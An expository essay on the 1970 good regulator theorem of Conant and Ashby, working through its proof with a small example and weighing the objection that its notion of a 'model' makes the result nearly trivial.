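# Is the good regulator theorem trivial? The objection that every deterministic regulator counts as a model

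## What Conant and Ashby proved

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It concerns regulators, which are devices, organisms or people that keep some outcome steady while conditions around them change. Roger Conant, an information engineer at the University of Illinois, and W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, published it in 1970 in a paper titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, which is also the theorem's popular summary.

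Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* collects papers from psychology, neuroscience and robotics that cite the theorem as proof that a brain or a robot needs an internal model of its world. Critics answer that the theorem is nearly trivial, because a "model" in the proof amounts to a rule that fixes one action for each state of the system. The proof takes about a page and uses only elementary probability.

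When Conant and Ashby wrote, engineers treated modelling as one method among several. Someone designing traffic control for an airport might begin with a model of the flows around it, and a sponsor might reasonably object that another approach would be cheaper. Many people had suggested that the brain works by building models of its environment, but as far as Conant and Ashby knew, nobody had offered this as more than a possibility. They said they aimed to move model-making "from optional to compulsory". If a proof existed, the airport designer could start on a model without fearing that the work would turn out useless, and neurophysiologists would know in advance that the brain, as the regulator of its owner's survival, has to model its environment.

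### States, actions and outcomes

The paper takes its general picture of regulation from G. Sommerhoff's 1950 book *Analytical Biology* and illustrates it with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird's angle of approach, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture all vary, and these outside causes make up the disturbance, D. The disturbance determines the system state, S, which here covers everything in the dynamics of bird and gun except the hunter's brain. The action, R, is what happens in the brain, which Conant and Ashby call a regulatory event. R and S together determine the outcome, Z, which is a hit or a miss. Some of the possible outcomes form a "good" set, G, and the hunter regulates well if the outcome is in G whatever the disturbance.

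Three mappings relate these variables. A mapping assigns each element of one set exactly one element of another, and it can assign the same one to several elements. The mapping φ takes each disturbance to a system state, and ρ takes each disturbance to an action. The mapping ψ takes each pair of action and system state to an outcome, so it works as an outcome table. Regulation is perfect when ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) belongs to G for every disturbance d.

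Conant and Ashby simplify this setup for their proof by leaving out the disturbance. They treat the system state as random, with a fixed probability distribution p(S) that gives how often each state occurs. They define a regulator as a conditional distribution p(R|S), which gives the probability of each action in each system state. John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that this is a substantial change. A regulator described by p(R|S) responds to the exact state of the system, so the definition doesn't allow for a regulator that can only partly detect that state.

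The theorem also leaves out time. *good regulator theorem* (2021), a short note for people who work on reinforcement learning (machine learning in which a program learns actions from rewards), describes the setup as a single-step decision problem. The system is in some state, the regulator takes one action, and an outcome follows.

A small example will serve for everything that comes after. The system has three states, s1, s2 and s3, the regulator has three actions, r1, r2 and r3, and there are three possible outcomes, a, b and c. The outcome table is this:

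| Action | s1 (probability 1/2) | s2 (probability 1/4) | s3 (probability 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | a | b | c |
| r2 | b | a | a |
| r3 | c | a | c |

Two actions tie when they give the same outcome in the same state. In the table, actions r2 and r3 tie in s2, where both give a, and r1 and r3 tie in s3, where both give c.

A regulator for this system is defined by nine probabilities, one for each action in each state, and the three for each state add up to one. If all nine are zeros and ones, the regulator is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. A mapping h from states to actions then describes it completely: R = h(S). It can be written as a list of its actions in s1, s2 and s3, so (r1, r2, r2) is the regulator that takes r1 in the first state and r2 in the other two. With three choices in each of three states, there are 27 deterministic regulators.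 Three of these are constant regulators, which take the same action in every state, for example (r1, r1, r1).

### Entropy as the measure of success

Conant and Ashby consider several ways of scoring a regulator. One is to ask whether the outcome always falls in the good set G. Where outcomes are numbers, one could ask instead whether their root-mean-square error is small. The paper settles on the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), which is Shannon's measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

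H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where the sum runs over all outcomes z. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. If one outcome is certain, the entropy is zero. Two equally likely outcomes give one bit, and four equally likely outcomes give two.

In the running example, the system states have an entropy of 1.5 bits. The state with probability 1/2 contributes half a bit, as does each of the two states with probability 1/4. The constant regulator (r1, r1, r1) turns s1 into a, s2 into b and s3 into c, so the outcome entropy H(Z) is also 1.5 bits. A better regulator would lower H(Z), and an optimal regulator makes it as small as the outcome table allows for the given p(S).

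Entropy is preferable because it still works when outcomes can only be sorted into kinds. Conant and Ashby mention the species of fish that a trawler catches and the chain of amino acids that a ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins) produces, neither of which has a sensible average. For numerical outcomes, the measures tend to rise and fall together. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) gives the entropy of an error signal whose values are independent and follow a bell curve with variance σ² as ½ log(2πeσ²), so shrinking the fluctuations lowers the entropy.

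Entropy does not measure whether the outcome is good, which people usually care about. If a regulator misses the pheasant every time, its outcome has zero entropy, the best possible value. The note *good regulator theorem* gives the example of an agent that closes its eyes, which would count as optimal if doing so always led to the same end state. Thobani, crediting a reviewer, suggests a more charitable reading, that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and where that range lies was a matter of choice. That seems a fair guess about their motives, but the set G plays no part in the proof.

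The paper also separates two kinds of regulation by how information reaches the regulator. When a cow's blood temperature falls, a centre in its brain generates more heat. This is error-controlled regulation, because the response starts only after the temperature has fallen. But if ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin register the cold first, and its blood temperature rises without falling beforehand. This is cause-controlled regulation, because the response starts from the disturbance. Conant had argued in a 1969 paper that error-controlled regulation can never bring H(Z) to zero, since some error must remain to drive the correction, while cause-controlled regulation can in principle be perfect. He and Ashby focus on cause-controlled regulation, though they add that much of what they say holds for both kinds.

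### Homomorphism and isomorphism

Conant and Ashby found it harder to define a model than to define regulation. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is plainly a model, with every length reduced in the same proportion. A relief model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, and a subway map keeps only the connections between stations. One can move from the obvious cases to very remote ones by small steps, and Conant and Ashby found no natural boundary along the way, so they turned to the mathematics of mappings that preserve structure.

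A homomorphism is a mapping from one structure to another that respects the operations on both, although it may merge distinct elements. Take a clock that counts the hours from 0 to 23 and an ordinary dial that counts twelve. The mapping that sends each hour on the first clock to the matching position on the second merges three in the morning with three in the afternoon. It still respects the passing of time: one can move the first clock on by five hours and then translate, or translate first and then move the dial on by five hours, and the hand ends up in the same place. In symbols, if δ combines elements in the first structure and δ′ combines them in the second, then h is a homomorphism when

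h(δ(x, y)) = δ′(h(x), h(y))

for all x and y. An isomorphism is a homomorphism that merges nothing and leaves nothing out, so that one can reverse it. Two 24-hour clocks, one with Arabic and one with Roman numerals, are isomorphic.

The same idea extends to machines with inputs, internal states and outputs. Conant and Ashby quote a definition from a 1966 textbook by Hartmanis and Stearns, in which one machine is a homomorphic image of another if their inputs, states and outputs can be mapped so that corresponding inputs always lead, through corresponding states, to corresponding outputs. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes the intuition behind this family of definitions as the model behaving like a coarse-grained version of the thing it models.

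After reviewing several such definitions, the paper adopts a much lighter one for the theorem. Let the system and the regulator receive a common input i. Write σ(i) for the state that the system goes into and ρ(i) for the action that the regulator takes. Conant and Ashby ask that there be a mapping h with

ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every input i.

For every input, the regulator's action equals h applied to the system's state. Conant and Ashby call this a type of isomorphism, but the formula allows h to map different states to the same action, so in standard terminology it is at most a homomorphism. The formula also omits the part of the machine definition that specifies how one internal state leads to the next.

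### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator of a system has actions that depend on the system's states through a mapping h from S to R. "Simplest" here means only that every probability in p(R|S) is zero or one, a definition given at the end of the proof. Conant and Ashby also paraphrase the result more loosely, saying that the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

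Conant and Ashby take the outcome table ψ and the distribution p(S) as given. Choosing p(R|S) then determines the probability of every outcome, because p(z) is the sum of p(s) × p(r|s) over all the pairs of action and state that lead to z. So H(Z) depends only on p(R|S), and the best regulators are the conditional distributions that make H(Z) smallest.

Conant and Ashby next assume, for simplicity, that all optimal regulators produce the same outcome distribution p(Z). This is true in the running example, where every optimal regulator yields a with certainty, but it fails if one cell of the table is changed so that r2 gives c instead of a in s3. Every action then gives c in s3 and no action gives c in s2, so no regulator can hold the outcome constant. The best a regulator can do is produce one outcome with probability 3/4 and another with probability 1/4, for an entropy of 0.81 bits, and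 different optimal regulators do this with different outcomes. For example, one produces mostly a and sometimes c, while another produces mostly c and sometimes b. Conant and Ashby say that allowing for such cases would complicate the proof without changing it in any essential way. They are right, and in fact the steps that follow do not use the assumption.

Most of the substance is in a lemma about optimal regulators. In any system state that occurs with positive probability, such a regulator may use several actions, but they must all lead to the same outcome.

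The proof goes by contradiction. Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes takes r1 and sometimes r2 in some state s, and that these lead to different outcomes, z1 and z2. Let p1 and p2 be the total probabilities of the two outcomes, counting contributions from every state, and label them so that p1 is at least as large as p2. Now adjust the regulator in state s alone, taking r1 a little more often and r2 a little less. This moves some amount of probability Δ from z2 to z1 and leaves every other outcome as it was. The part of the entropy that changes is

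−(p1 + Δ) log₂(p1 + Δ) − (p2 − Δ) log₂(p2 − Δ),

and its slope with respect to Δ is log₂[(p2 − Δ)/(p1 + Δ)]. For any positive Δ the fraction is below one, so the slope is negative and the entropy falls. The regulator was supposed to have the lowest entropy possible, and the adjustment has produced a lower one, which is the contradiction. If z1 and z2 start out equally likely the argument still works, because a shift in either direction makes them unequal.

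The running example shows the lemma at work. Consider a regulator that plays r2 in s2 and s3, which gives a both times, but in s1 splits evenly between r1, which gives a, and r2, which gives b. Outcome a then has probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4, outcome b has the remaining 1/4, and H(Z) is 0.81 bits. Since a is the likelier outcome, the regulator should shift toward r1 in s1. The following values show what happens as it does so, with the actions in s2 and s3 unchanged:

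| Probability of r1 in s1 | p(a) | p(b) | H(Z) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1/4 | 5/8 | 3/8 | 0.95 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.81 |
| 3/4 | 7/8 | 1/8 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With r1 certain in s1, the outcome is always a and the entropy is zero.

The lemma shows that under an optimal regulator the outcome is a function of the system state. This holds even when the lowest achievable entropy is above zero, as in the altered table, where the outcome varies between states but not within a state. The lemma does not by itself show that the action is a function of the state, because an optimal regulator may switch between actions that produce the same outcome in that state.

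The last step deals with states in which the regulator uses more than one action. For each such state, Conant and Ashby pick one of those actions, give it probability one, and give the others probability zero. By the lemma, these actions all led to the same outcome, so p(Z) doesn't change and the regulator is still optimal. Now p(R|S) contains only zeros and ones, so it is a mapping h from S to R, which completes the proof. Conant and Ashby call this the simplest optimal regulator "in an obvious sense".

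In the running example, the optimal regulators always produce a, which is the only outcome that can occur in all three states because no action gives b in s3 and none gives c in s2. To get a every time, the regulator must take r1 in s1 and r2 in s3, but it can take either r2 or r3 in s2. Two deterministic regulators therefore reach zero entropy, (r1, r2, r2) and (r1, r3, r2). So does any regulator that takes the same actions in s1 and s3 but tosses a coin, fair or biased, between r2 and r3 in s2. The last step of the proof removes the coin and leaves one of the two deterministic regulators, but the choice between them is arbitrary. The two are different mappings. The first merges s2 and s3 because it takes the same action in both, while the second takes a different action in each state, so one could work out the state from the action.

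Conant and Ashby acknowledge that regulators with leftover randomness, like the coin-tossers above, can be just as successful, but set them aside as unnecessarily complex. They also observe that the result narrows the search for the best regulator to mappings from S to R. This makes the search easier, because the possible conditional distributions form a continuum, while a finite number of states and actions allows only finitely many mappings. In the running example, there are only 27 to check.

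The proof does not specify how the regulator gets its information, so Conant and Ashby apply it both to regulators that register the disturbance directly and to those that register it through its effects on the system. They regard the direct case as the stronger form of modelling, because there the system and the regulator receive the same input and h links their responses to it, as in ρ(i) = h(σ(i)).

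Their final comment relaxes the requirement that p(S) stay fixed. If the frequencies of the states drift slowly, the theorem applies to any stretch of time over which they are nearly constant, and the best mapping may change from one stretch to the next. In the altered table, for example, the outcome in s3 is always c, and the outcome in s2 is a or b. When s2 is slightly more likely than s3, the regulator achieves the lowest entropy by choosing r1 or r2 in s1, so that the outcome matches the one in s2. When s3 becomes more likely, the regulator does better by choosing r3 in s1, which produces c. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that follows such changes as a time-varying model.

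### A shorter proof from concavity

A shorter, more modern argument for the same conclusion also shows why the assumption about a unique p(Z) is unnecessary. It uses the concavity of entropy, which means that the entropy of a mixture of two probability distributions is at least the weighted average of their entropies. The entropy of the mixture is strictly greater than that average when the two distributions differ and both have positive weight.

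*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) applies this to a regulator that uses two actions in the same situation. The post covers a wider setting than the 1970 paper, with imperfect observation and chance in the outcome, but the argument carries over directly. Hold everything else about the regulator fixed, and let q be the share of the time that it takes the first of the two actions. The overall outcome distribution is then a mixture of two distributions, P1 with weight q and P2 with weight 1 − q, where P1 is what would result from always taking the first action and P2 from always taking the second. There are four cases:

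- P1 has the lower entropy, and the best choice is always to take the first action.
- P2 has the lower entropy, and the best choice is always to take the second.
- The entropies are equal but the distributions differ. Either pure choice is then better than any mixture.
- The distributions are identical, and the value of q makes no difference.

Randomizing is therefore harmless only in the last case. The table of entropies above is an example of the first case. Always taking r1 in s1 gives zero bits, and always taking r2 gives one bit. An even split between r1 and r2 gives 0.81 bits, which is higher than the 0.5-bit average of the two.

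One can also apply concavity to all the states at once. For each state, the possible probabilities of r1, r2 and r3 form a triangle, whose corners are the three ways of taking one action with certainty. A regulator is a choice of one point in each triangle. The set of all regulators is the product of the three triangles, a six-dimensional solid with flat faces, and its 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 corners are the deterministic regulators.

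Every other regulator is a mixture of corners. One could randomly choose an action for every state beforehand and follow the resulting list, instead of choosing when a state comes up. The probability of drawing a list h is the product of the probabilities p(h(s)|s) over the states s, and the outcome distribution is the average of the distributions that the lists produce, weighted by their probabilities. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of a mixed regulator is at least the weighted average of the entropies at the corners it mixes, and so at least the smallest of them. Some corner therefore has the lowest entropy in the set, which means that some deterministic regulator is optimal.

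The lemma follows from the same reasoning. If an optimal regulator is a mixture of several corners, all of them must produce the same p(Z), since otherwise the mixture would have a higher entropy than the best corner. Now suppose the regulator used two actions with different outcomes in a state that occurs with positive probability. Two of its corners would then differ only in their action in that state and would produce different outcome distributions, which is a contradiction. The proof concerns only the corners of a single optimal regulator, so it holds whether or not all optimal regulators share a p(Z).

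In the running example, the optimal regulators form a single edge of the solid. Its ends are the corners (r1, r2, r2) and (r1, r3, r2), and the regulators that toss a coin lie between them. The other 25 corners are also deterministic, but each leaves some entropy in the outcome.

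## The case that the theorem is trivial

Critics who call the theorem trivial mostly accept its proof. They object to its definition of "model", which requires only that the regulator's action be a deterministic function of the state. Ruffini, comparing several theorems of this kind, calls this notion of a model weak.

The objection is that the theorem has little content, not that its proof is easy. Easily proved results can still be useful. Mathematicians constantly use the pigeonhole principle (if ten letters go into nine boxes, some box holds at least two), which takes one line to prove. But someone who hears that a good regulator must be a model of its system expects to learn something substantial about the regulator. If nearly any regulator would count as a model, they have learned very little.

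### Good and bad regulators alike

The running example has 27 deterministic regulators. Each of them is a mapping from states to actions, so each is a model of the system in the sense of the proof. Working out H(Z) for all 27 gives this tally:

| H(Z) in bits | Number of deterministic regulators |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.81 | 14 |
| 1.00 | 4 |
| 1.50 | 7 |

Only two of the 27 "models" are optimal, while the bottom row contains more than three times as many.

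The constant regulator (r1, r1, r1), in the bottom row, leaves the outcome with as much entropy as the states have, so it removes none of the variation it was supposed to remove. No deterministic regulator does worse on this system. Still, h(s) = r1 for every s is a valid mapping, so by the definition this regulator is as much a model of the system as the two that hold the outcome at a.

### Ignoring the state and copying it

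A constant regulator can be good if we add a fourth action to the example, r4, that gives outcome a in every state. This matters because a defender can point out that the theorem is about good regulators and that always playing r1 is a bad one. With r4 there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 deterministic regulators, and 12 of them hold the outcome at a. One of the 12 is (r4, r4, r4), which plays r4 in every state.

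This regulator has zero outcome entropy, so it is optimal. All its probabilities are zeros and ones, so it also meets Conant and Ashby's standard of simplicity. Yet its action does not depend on the state of the system, and it would work equally well without sensors. An observer who sees it play r4 learns nothing about the state, whose entropy stays at 1.5 bits. In terms of the pheasant shoot, it is a hunter with a net so large that it catches the bird from any angle and in any wind. It would be odd to say that this hunter has a model of the bird, even though one can describe the hunter's behaviour as a mapping from the bird's flight to a single action.

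The theorem has no condition that rules out cases like r4, where one action always works. Conant and Ashby say that it holds under "very broad conditions", and the proof puts no restriction on the outcome table. It is fair to set r4 aside in engineering, because real systems seldom offer such an action, and where one exists nobody needs a theory of regulation. But to exclude r4 from the theorem, one would have to add an assumption that the regulation problem is hard in some specified way, and the conclusion's content would then come from that assumption.

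At the other extreme, a regulator that simply returns the state unchanged (an identity function) would also count as a model of the system, however complex the system is. Wentworth makes this point in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, where he calls the theorem's notion of a model "rather silly".

Such a regulator needs very little. Suppose a dial has 360 positions, and the regulator can set a pointer to any of the same positions. The outcome is the gap between the two. Anything might be turning the dial, such as the weather, a stock market or a person with complicated motives. The regulator is a wire that sends the dial's reading to the pointer. The gap is then always zero, so H(Z) is zero, and the wire is an optimal regulator and a "model" of whatever turns the dial. It would still be one if the weather replaced the stock market, as long as the dial still had 360 positions. A regulator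 that always set the pointer ten positions ahead of the dial would also be optimal, because the gap would always be ten and H(Z) would still be zero.

Copying doesn't guarantee success either. In the original three-action example, the regulator (r1, r2, r3) is a perfect copy because it answers each state with the action of the same number. But it is a mediocre regulator, since it gets outcome a in the first two states and c in the third, for an entropy of 0.81 bits.

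Wentworth traces the problem to the definition of a regulator as p(R|S). If the regulator receives the state itself, it doesn't have to infer the state, and R = h(S) only describes how it uses what it already has. In his account, Conant and Ashby prove that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent in behavior to one that first reconstructs the state and then picks an action from it. The actual regulator may contain no reconstruction, as is true of the wire. He writes that the paper has what "may be the most misleading title and summary" he has seen on a piece of mathematics.

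The thin definition also dismisses apparent counterexamples too easily. Virgo and colleagues note that Artificial Life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in software and robots, has produced many agents that carry out tasks apparently without a model. They cite, among others, the work of Valentino Braitenberg, who described simple vehicles whose sensors drive their motors directly. A vehicle with two light sensors wired to two wheels can steer toward a lamp, though nothing in it represents the lamp's position or predicts where the lamp will be. Yet if the state of the world at a given moment fixes the sensor readings, and the readings fix the speed of the wheels, then the vehicle's action is a function of the state and the vehicle counts as a model. It would still count if someone crossed the wires and it steered away from the lamp. No deterministic device that responds to the state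 could be a counterexample under this definition, so the claim that every good regulator is a model loses most of its interest.

### The same conclusion for any goal

So far the argument has kept entropy as the measure of success. It turns out that the conclusion hardly depends on the measure. Let c(z) be a cost attached to each outcome, chosen in any way whatever. The expected cost of a regulator is

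Σ p(s) Σ p(r|s) c(ψ(r, s)),

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. In each state, the inner sum is a weighted average of the costs of the available actions, and an average can't be lower than the smallest number in it. So the regulator can do no better than to put all the weight on a cheapest action in that state, choosing arbitrarily if there are several. Doing this in every state gives a mapping from states to actions, and the mapping is optimal. This takes three sentences and no lemma, and it establishes that for any cost function at all, some optimal regulator is a "model" of the system.

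The cost function can be arbitrary. Suppose that in the running example b costs nothing, a costs 1 and c costs 5. The best regulator is then (r2, r1, r2), which produces b in s1 and s2 but can do no better than a in s3, at an expected cost of 1/4. This regulator would be a model of the system, and so would the best regulator for the reverse preferences.

Let a cost 0, b cost 1 and c cost 2, and consider a regulator that makes the expected cost as large as possible. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so the same argument applies with the highest cost in place of the lowest. This regulator takes r3 in s1, r1 in s2, and either r1 or r3 in s3, for an expected cost of 1.75, the highest any regulator can reach. Its rule is a mapping from states to actions. For expected cost, then, the reasoning that makes a perfect regulator a model of its system also makes the worst possible regulator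 a model of it.

The post *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* reaches a similar conclusion by showing that the regulator problem is ordinary decision theory in unfamiliar notation. It starts from Conant and Ashby's set of good outcomes. Given any function that scores outcomes, the post defines the good outcomes for each state as the best-scoring ones that any action can reach in that state. An action then produces a good outcome exactly when it is optimal in ordinary decision theory. In this notation the theorem becomes a(ω) = h(X(ω)) for *some* function h, where ω is the underlying condition of the world, X(ω) is the state of the system and a(ω) is the action.

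Written this way, the equation implies slightly more than determinism. If ω stands for the disturbance, the best action need not respond to any feature of the disturbance that leaves the system's state unchanged. A hunter need not distinguish a northerly gust caused by a storm from one caused by a gap in the hedge, if both affect the bird and the gun identically. This is correct and mildly useful, but it only describes what the regulator can ignore. It places no lower limit on what the regulator must know, because the constant regulator ignores everything and still satisfies the equation.

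Conant and Ashby's entropy version is stronger in some respects than the cost version. With costs, an optimal regulator may randomize between actions that lead to different outcomes, provided the outcomes cost the same. If a and b both cost nothing and c costs 1, a regulator in state s1 can toss a coin between r1, which gives a, and r2, which gives b, and still be optimal. Under entropy that coin toss is not optimal, because it spreads the outcome over two values. So the lemma that an optimal regulator produces a single outcome in each state depends on entropy or on something like it.

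Entropy also makes the choices in different states interact. The best choice in s1 can depend on which outcomes the regulator produces in other states, since the aim is for the outcomes to agree with one another, whereas with costs one can settle each state separately. Wentworth finds the entropy problem in some ways more interesting for this reason. The saboteur's case also changes, because maximizing entropy in the running example requires randomizing. The highest entropy any regulator can produce there is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, with all three outcomes equally likely, and no deterministic regulator gets above 1.5 bits.

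These differences affect the mathematics of the lemma, but they don't justify calling the regulator a "model". The critics reject the step from "some optimal regulator is deterministic" to "some optimal regulator is a model", and that step is the same under entropy as under any cost function.

### A policy under another name

Reinforcement learning distinguishes two things that the 1970 paper conflates. A policy gives an action for each state, while a transition model describes what would follow from each action in each state, including actions that nobody takes. In the theorem, p(R|S) is the policy and the outcome table ψ serves as the transition model. Conant and Ashby conclude that the best regulator is a model, but the regulator they describe is a policy.

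An optimal policy can contain very little of the outcome table. The regulator (r1, r2, r2) is a list of three actions, while the table has nine cells. With three possible outcomes in each cell, the system could have had any of 3⁹ = 19,683 tables. Suppose an engineer learns that (r1, r2, r2) holds the outcome constant, but not at which value. The three cells the regulator uses must then agree, which they can do in three ways, and the other six can contain anything. That leaves 3 × 3⁶ = 2,187 tables. The engineer has ruled out eight of every nine tables but knows nothing about what r3 does in any state.

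The distinction matters in practice because people in the field argue about which of the two a program should learn. A model-based program learns a transition model and uses it to plan. A model-free program learns directly which actions score well. Suppose a model-free program faces the running example and earns a point whenever the outcome is a. It tries each action many times in each state, keeps the average score for every combination, and settles on the action with the highest average in each state. It will end up with one of the two optimal regulators. Its records for s1 will show that r2 and r3 both score zero, but not that r2 leads to b and r3 to c, because the program never needed to tell those outcomes apart.

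Under the theorem's definition, a deterministic policy learned by model-free reinforcement learning is a model of the system. The definition makes every method that produces a deterministic policy model-based, so it can't settle whether model-based or model-free learning is better. Citing the theorem to show that a capable program must learn a transition model confuses two meanings of "model", since a program without a transition model can meet the theorem's definition.

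Reinforcement learning has a version of the mathematical fact. In a standard problem with finitely many states and actions, where the program sees the state and later rewards count for less than earlier ones, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Textbooks present this as a convenience that lets one search only the deterministic policies for the best one, rather than as a discovery about models.

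A post titled *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* extends the charge of triviality to a whole family of results. It argues that to choose the policy with the highest expected utility, one needs only a model of the utility itself, meaning how well each policy would do on average. A model of the outcomes is also sufficient, but it is more than one needs. For a reinforcement learner, this means that a good estimate of the value of its policies matters most, and a model of the environment is comparatively unimportant. That fits the model-free program above, which kept average scores and no record of outcomes.

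The post's author, a graduate student at the University of Illinois, where Conant and Ashby had worked, also asked a friend and a teacher in electrical and computer engineering about the internal model principle. Under this separate theorem of control theory from the 1970s, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. Neither recognized the name. After hearing an explanation, the teacher called the theorem trivial and said that was probably why nobody knew about it. The author concedes that the sample is skewed, and the story is about a related theorem with much heavier assumptions, so it's poor evidence about the 1970 paper.

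A reply under the post carries more weight. Its writer "totally" endorses the post's view of the original good regulator theorem, and endorses it "at least somewhat" even for "my own version". The reply is almost certainly Wentworth's, since the post responds to his version of the theorem. If so, the person best known for trying to repair the theorem agrees that the original had little content.

### Does the condition exclude anything?

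The obvious reply is that the critics have misread the theorem, which gives a necessary condition for being a good regulator. Such a condition can be informative even if some bad regulators also meet it. For example, the statement that every prime number above 2 is odd rules out half of all whole numbers, even though many odd numbers, such as 9 and 15, aren't prime. Conant and Ashby said only that good regulators must be models, so the 25 bad mappings in the running example can be models without contradicting them.

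This reply is right, within limits, so the count of 27 is not enough on its own to establish the objection. The condition excludes regulators that randomize. By one measure, that is nearly all of them, because the deterministic regulators are only the 27 corners of the solid of possible regulators, and one picked at random would almost surely fail the test. The narrower search that Conant and Ashby pointed to is a real saving, but the search can still be very large. With 20 states and 10 actions there are 10²⁰ mappings, and the theorem does not help in choosing which to try first.

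The problem is what the condition excludes. Consider a slightly noisy regulator that takes r3 in s2 and r2 in s3, and in s1 takes r1 with probability 0.99 and r2 with probability 0.01. It produces outcome a except when it takes r2 in s1, which happens once in 200 trials on average. The table below compares it with some deterministic regulators. The third column gives the information the action carries about the state, which is the number of bits by which learning the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about it. The maximum is 1.5 bits.

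| Regulator | H(Z) in bits | Information about the state, in bits | Model by the 1970 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (r1, r3, r2), optimal | 0 | 1.50 | yes |
| (r1, r2, r2), optimal | 0 | 1.00 | yes |
| The noisy regulator | 0.05 | 1.46 | no |
| (r1, r2, r3), which copies the state | 0.81 | 1.50 | yes |
| (r1, r1, r1), constant | 1.50 | 0 | yes |

The noisy regulator does better than 25 of the 27 deterministic ones, and one could infer the state from its actions almost perfectly. Yet it doesn't count as a model, because it doesn't always take the same action in a given state. The regulator that always plays r1 does count as a model, although it performs as badly as any deterministic regulator can and its actions carry no information about the state. When people say that a regulator models its system, they presumably don't mean a property that the constant regulator has and the noisy one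 lacks.

A further problem is that the condition doesn't depend on the system. R = h(S) mentions neither the outcome table nor the probabilities of the states, yet a model *of that system*, as the title has it, should stop being a model of it if the system changes enough. Suppose we swap the effects of r1 and r2 in every state of the running example. The regulator (r1, r2, r2), which used to get a every time, now gets b in s1 and s2 and c in s3, for an entropy of 0.81 bits. It still counts as a model, because the same 27 mappings are models of every system with three states and three actions, no matter what the actions do.

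The ban on randomizing also has little to do with modelling. It holds because the rest of the system, which Conant and Ashby describe as the regulator's "opponent", has a fixed distribution p(S) that doesn't depend on what the regulator does. Against an opponent that adapts, randomizing can be the best policy. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose to anyone who notices, and the only safe strategy is to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Even a player with an excellent model of the opponent would have good reason to toss the coin.

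As a claim about good regulation, the theorem is that a regulator gains nothing by acting at random if it sees the exact state of the system and the system doesn't react to its strategy. This is true and worth knowing, but few readers would guess it from the title. The lemma is more specific, because the actions that an optimal regulator may mix in a given state depend on the outcome table. But the lemma is about outcomes, and Conant and Ashby need the word "simplest" to get from outcomes to a mapping.

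## What the word "simplest" does

Under the lemma, an optimal regulator may randomize in a given state only among actions that lead to the same outcome. Conant and Ashby rule out even this randomization with the word "simplest". According to the triviality objection, that is all the word does, which is correct for a regulator that reads the state of the system directly.

In the 1970 proof, the word "simplest" only rules out choosing at random between equally good actions. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), a post that explains the proof to newcomers, treats the absence of unnecessary randomness as a second requirement for a good regulator, alongside low entropy, and invites readers to debate whether this is convincing.

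Without ties, the requirement removes nothing. If only one action leads to the outcome that an optimal regulator produces in a given state, the regulator must take that action every time, so it is deterministic. A tie also makes no difference if optimal regulators never take the tied actions, as with r1 and r3 in s3 of the running example. The tie that matters in that example is between r2 and r3 in s2. If r3 gave b instead of a in s2, (r1, r2, r2) would be the only optimal regulator, and the theorem would hold for this example without the word "simplest".

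Where such ties exist, the wording of the theorem is close to circular. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator is a mapping from states to actions, but Conant and Ashby call this regulator the simplest "since it is in fact a mapping". With that definition substituted, the theorem becomes the claim that an optimal regulator which is a mapping is a mapping. The existence of such a regulator still needs proof, and the lemma provides it by showing that removing the coin never raises the entropy.

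The same circularity affects their remark that optimal regulators which are not models "are all unnecessarily complex". Under this definition, those regulators count as complex because they are not models, so the remark is not a separate finding about them. Virgo and colleagues cite the remark when they point out that the theorem covers only some good regulators.

### Rival measures of simplicity

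"Simplest" suggests a ranking, and the abstract of the 1970 paper refers to a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple". But in the proof, any optimal regulator whose probabilities are all zeros and ones counts as simplest, so there can be several. If a system has ten states, and in each state exactly two of the regulator's responses produce the outcome it aims for, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 "simplest" regulators.

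The running example has two such regulators, and they are not equally simple in any everyday sense. The table compares them with a regulator that, in s2, tosses a fair coin to choose between r2 and r3. Action entropy, H(R), is the entropy of the regulator's actions. It includes variation due to the coin, which the information about the state leaves out.

| Regulator | Distinct actions | Action entropy, in bits | Information about the state, in bits | "Simplest" by the 1970 standard |
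|---|---|---|---|---|
| (r1, r2, r2) | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | yes |
| (r1, r3, r2) | 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | yes |
| Fair coin in s2 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.16 | no |

The regulator (r1, r2, r2), which merges s2 with s3, is simpler by every measure in the table than (r1, r3, r2), which merges nothing. The coin-tosser's entropy and information both fall between theirs. If simplicity meant carrying little information about the state, the coin-tosser would be simpler than a regulator that counts as simplest under the theorem.

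The abstract states that a maximally simple and successful regulator is isomorphic with its system, which would mean that no two states share an action. In the running example, (r1, r3, r2) fits this description, but it is the more complicated of the two regulators. A stricter demand for simplicity would select (r1, r2, r2), which keeps less of the system's structure and so fits the claim about models less well. Both regulators satisfy the theorem only because its standard of simplicity ignores how many states a regulator merges.

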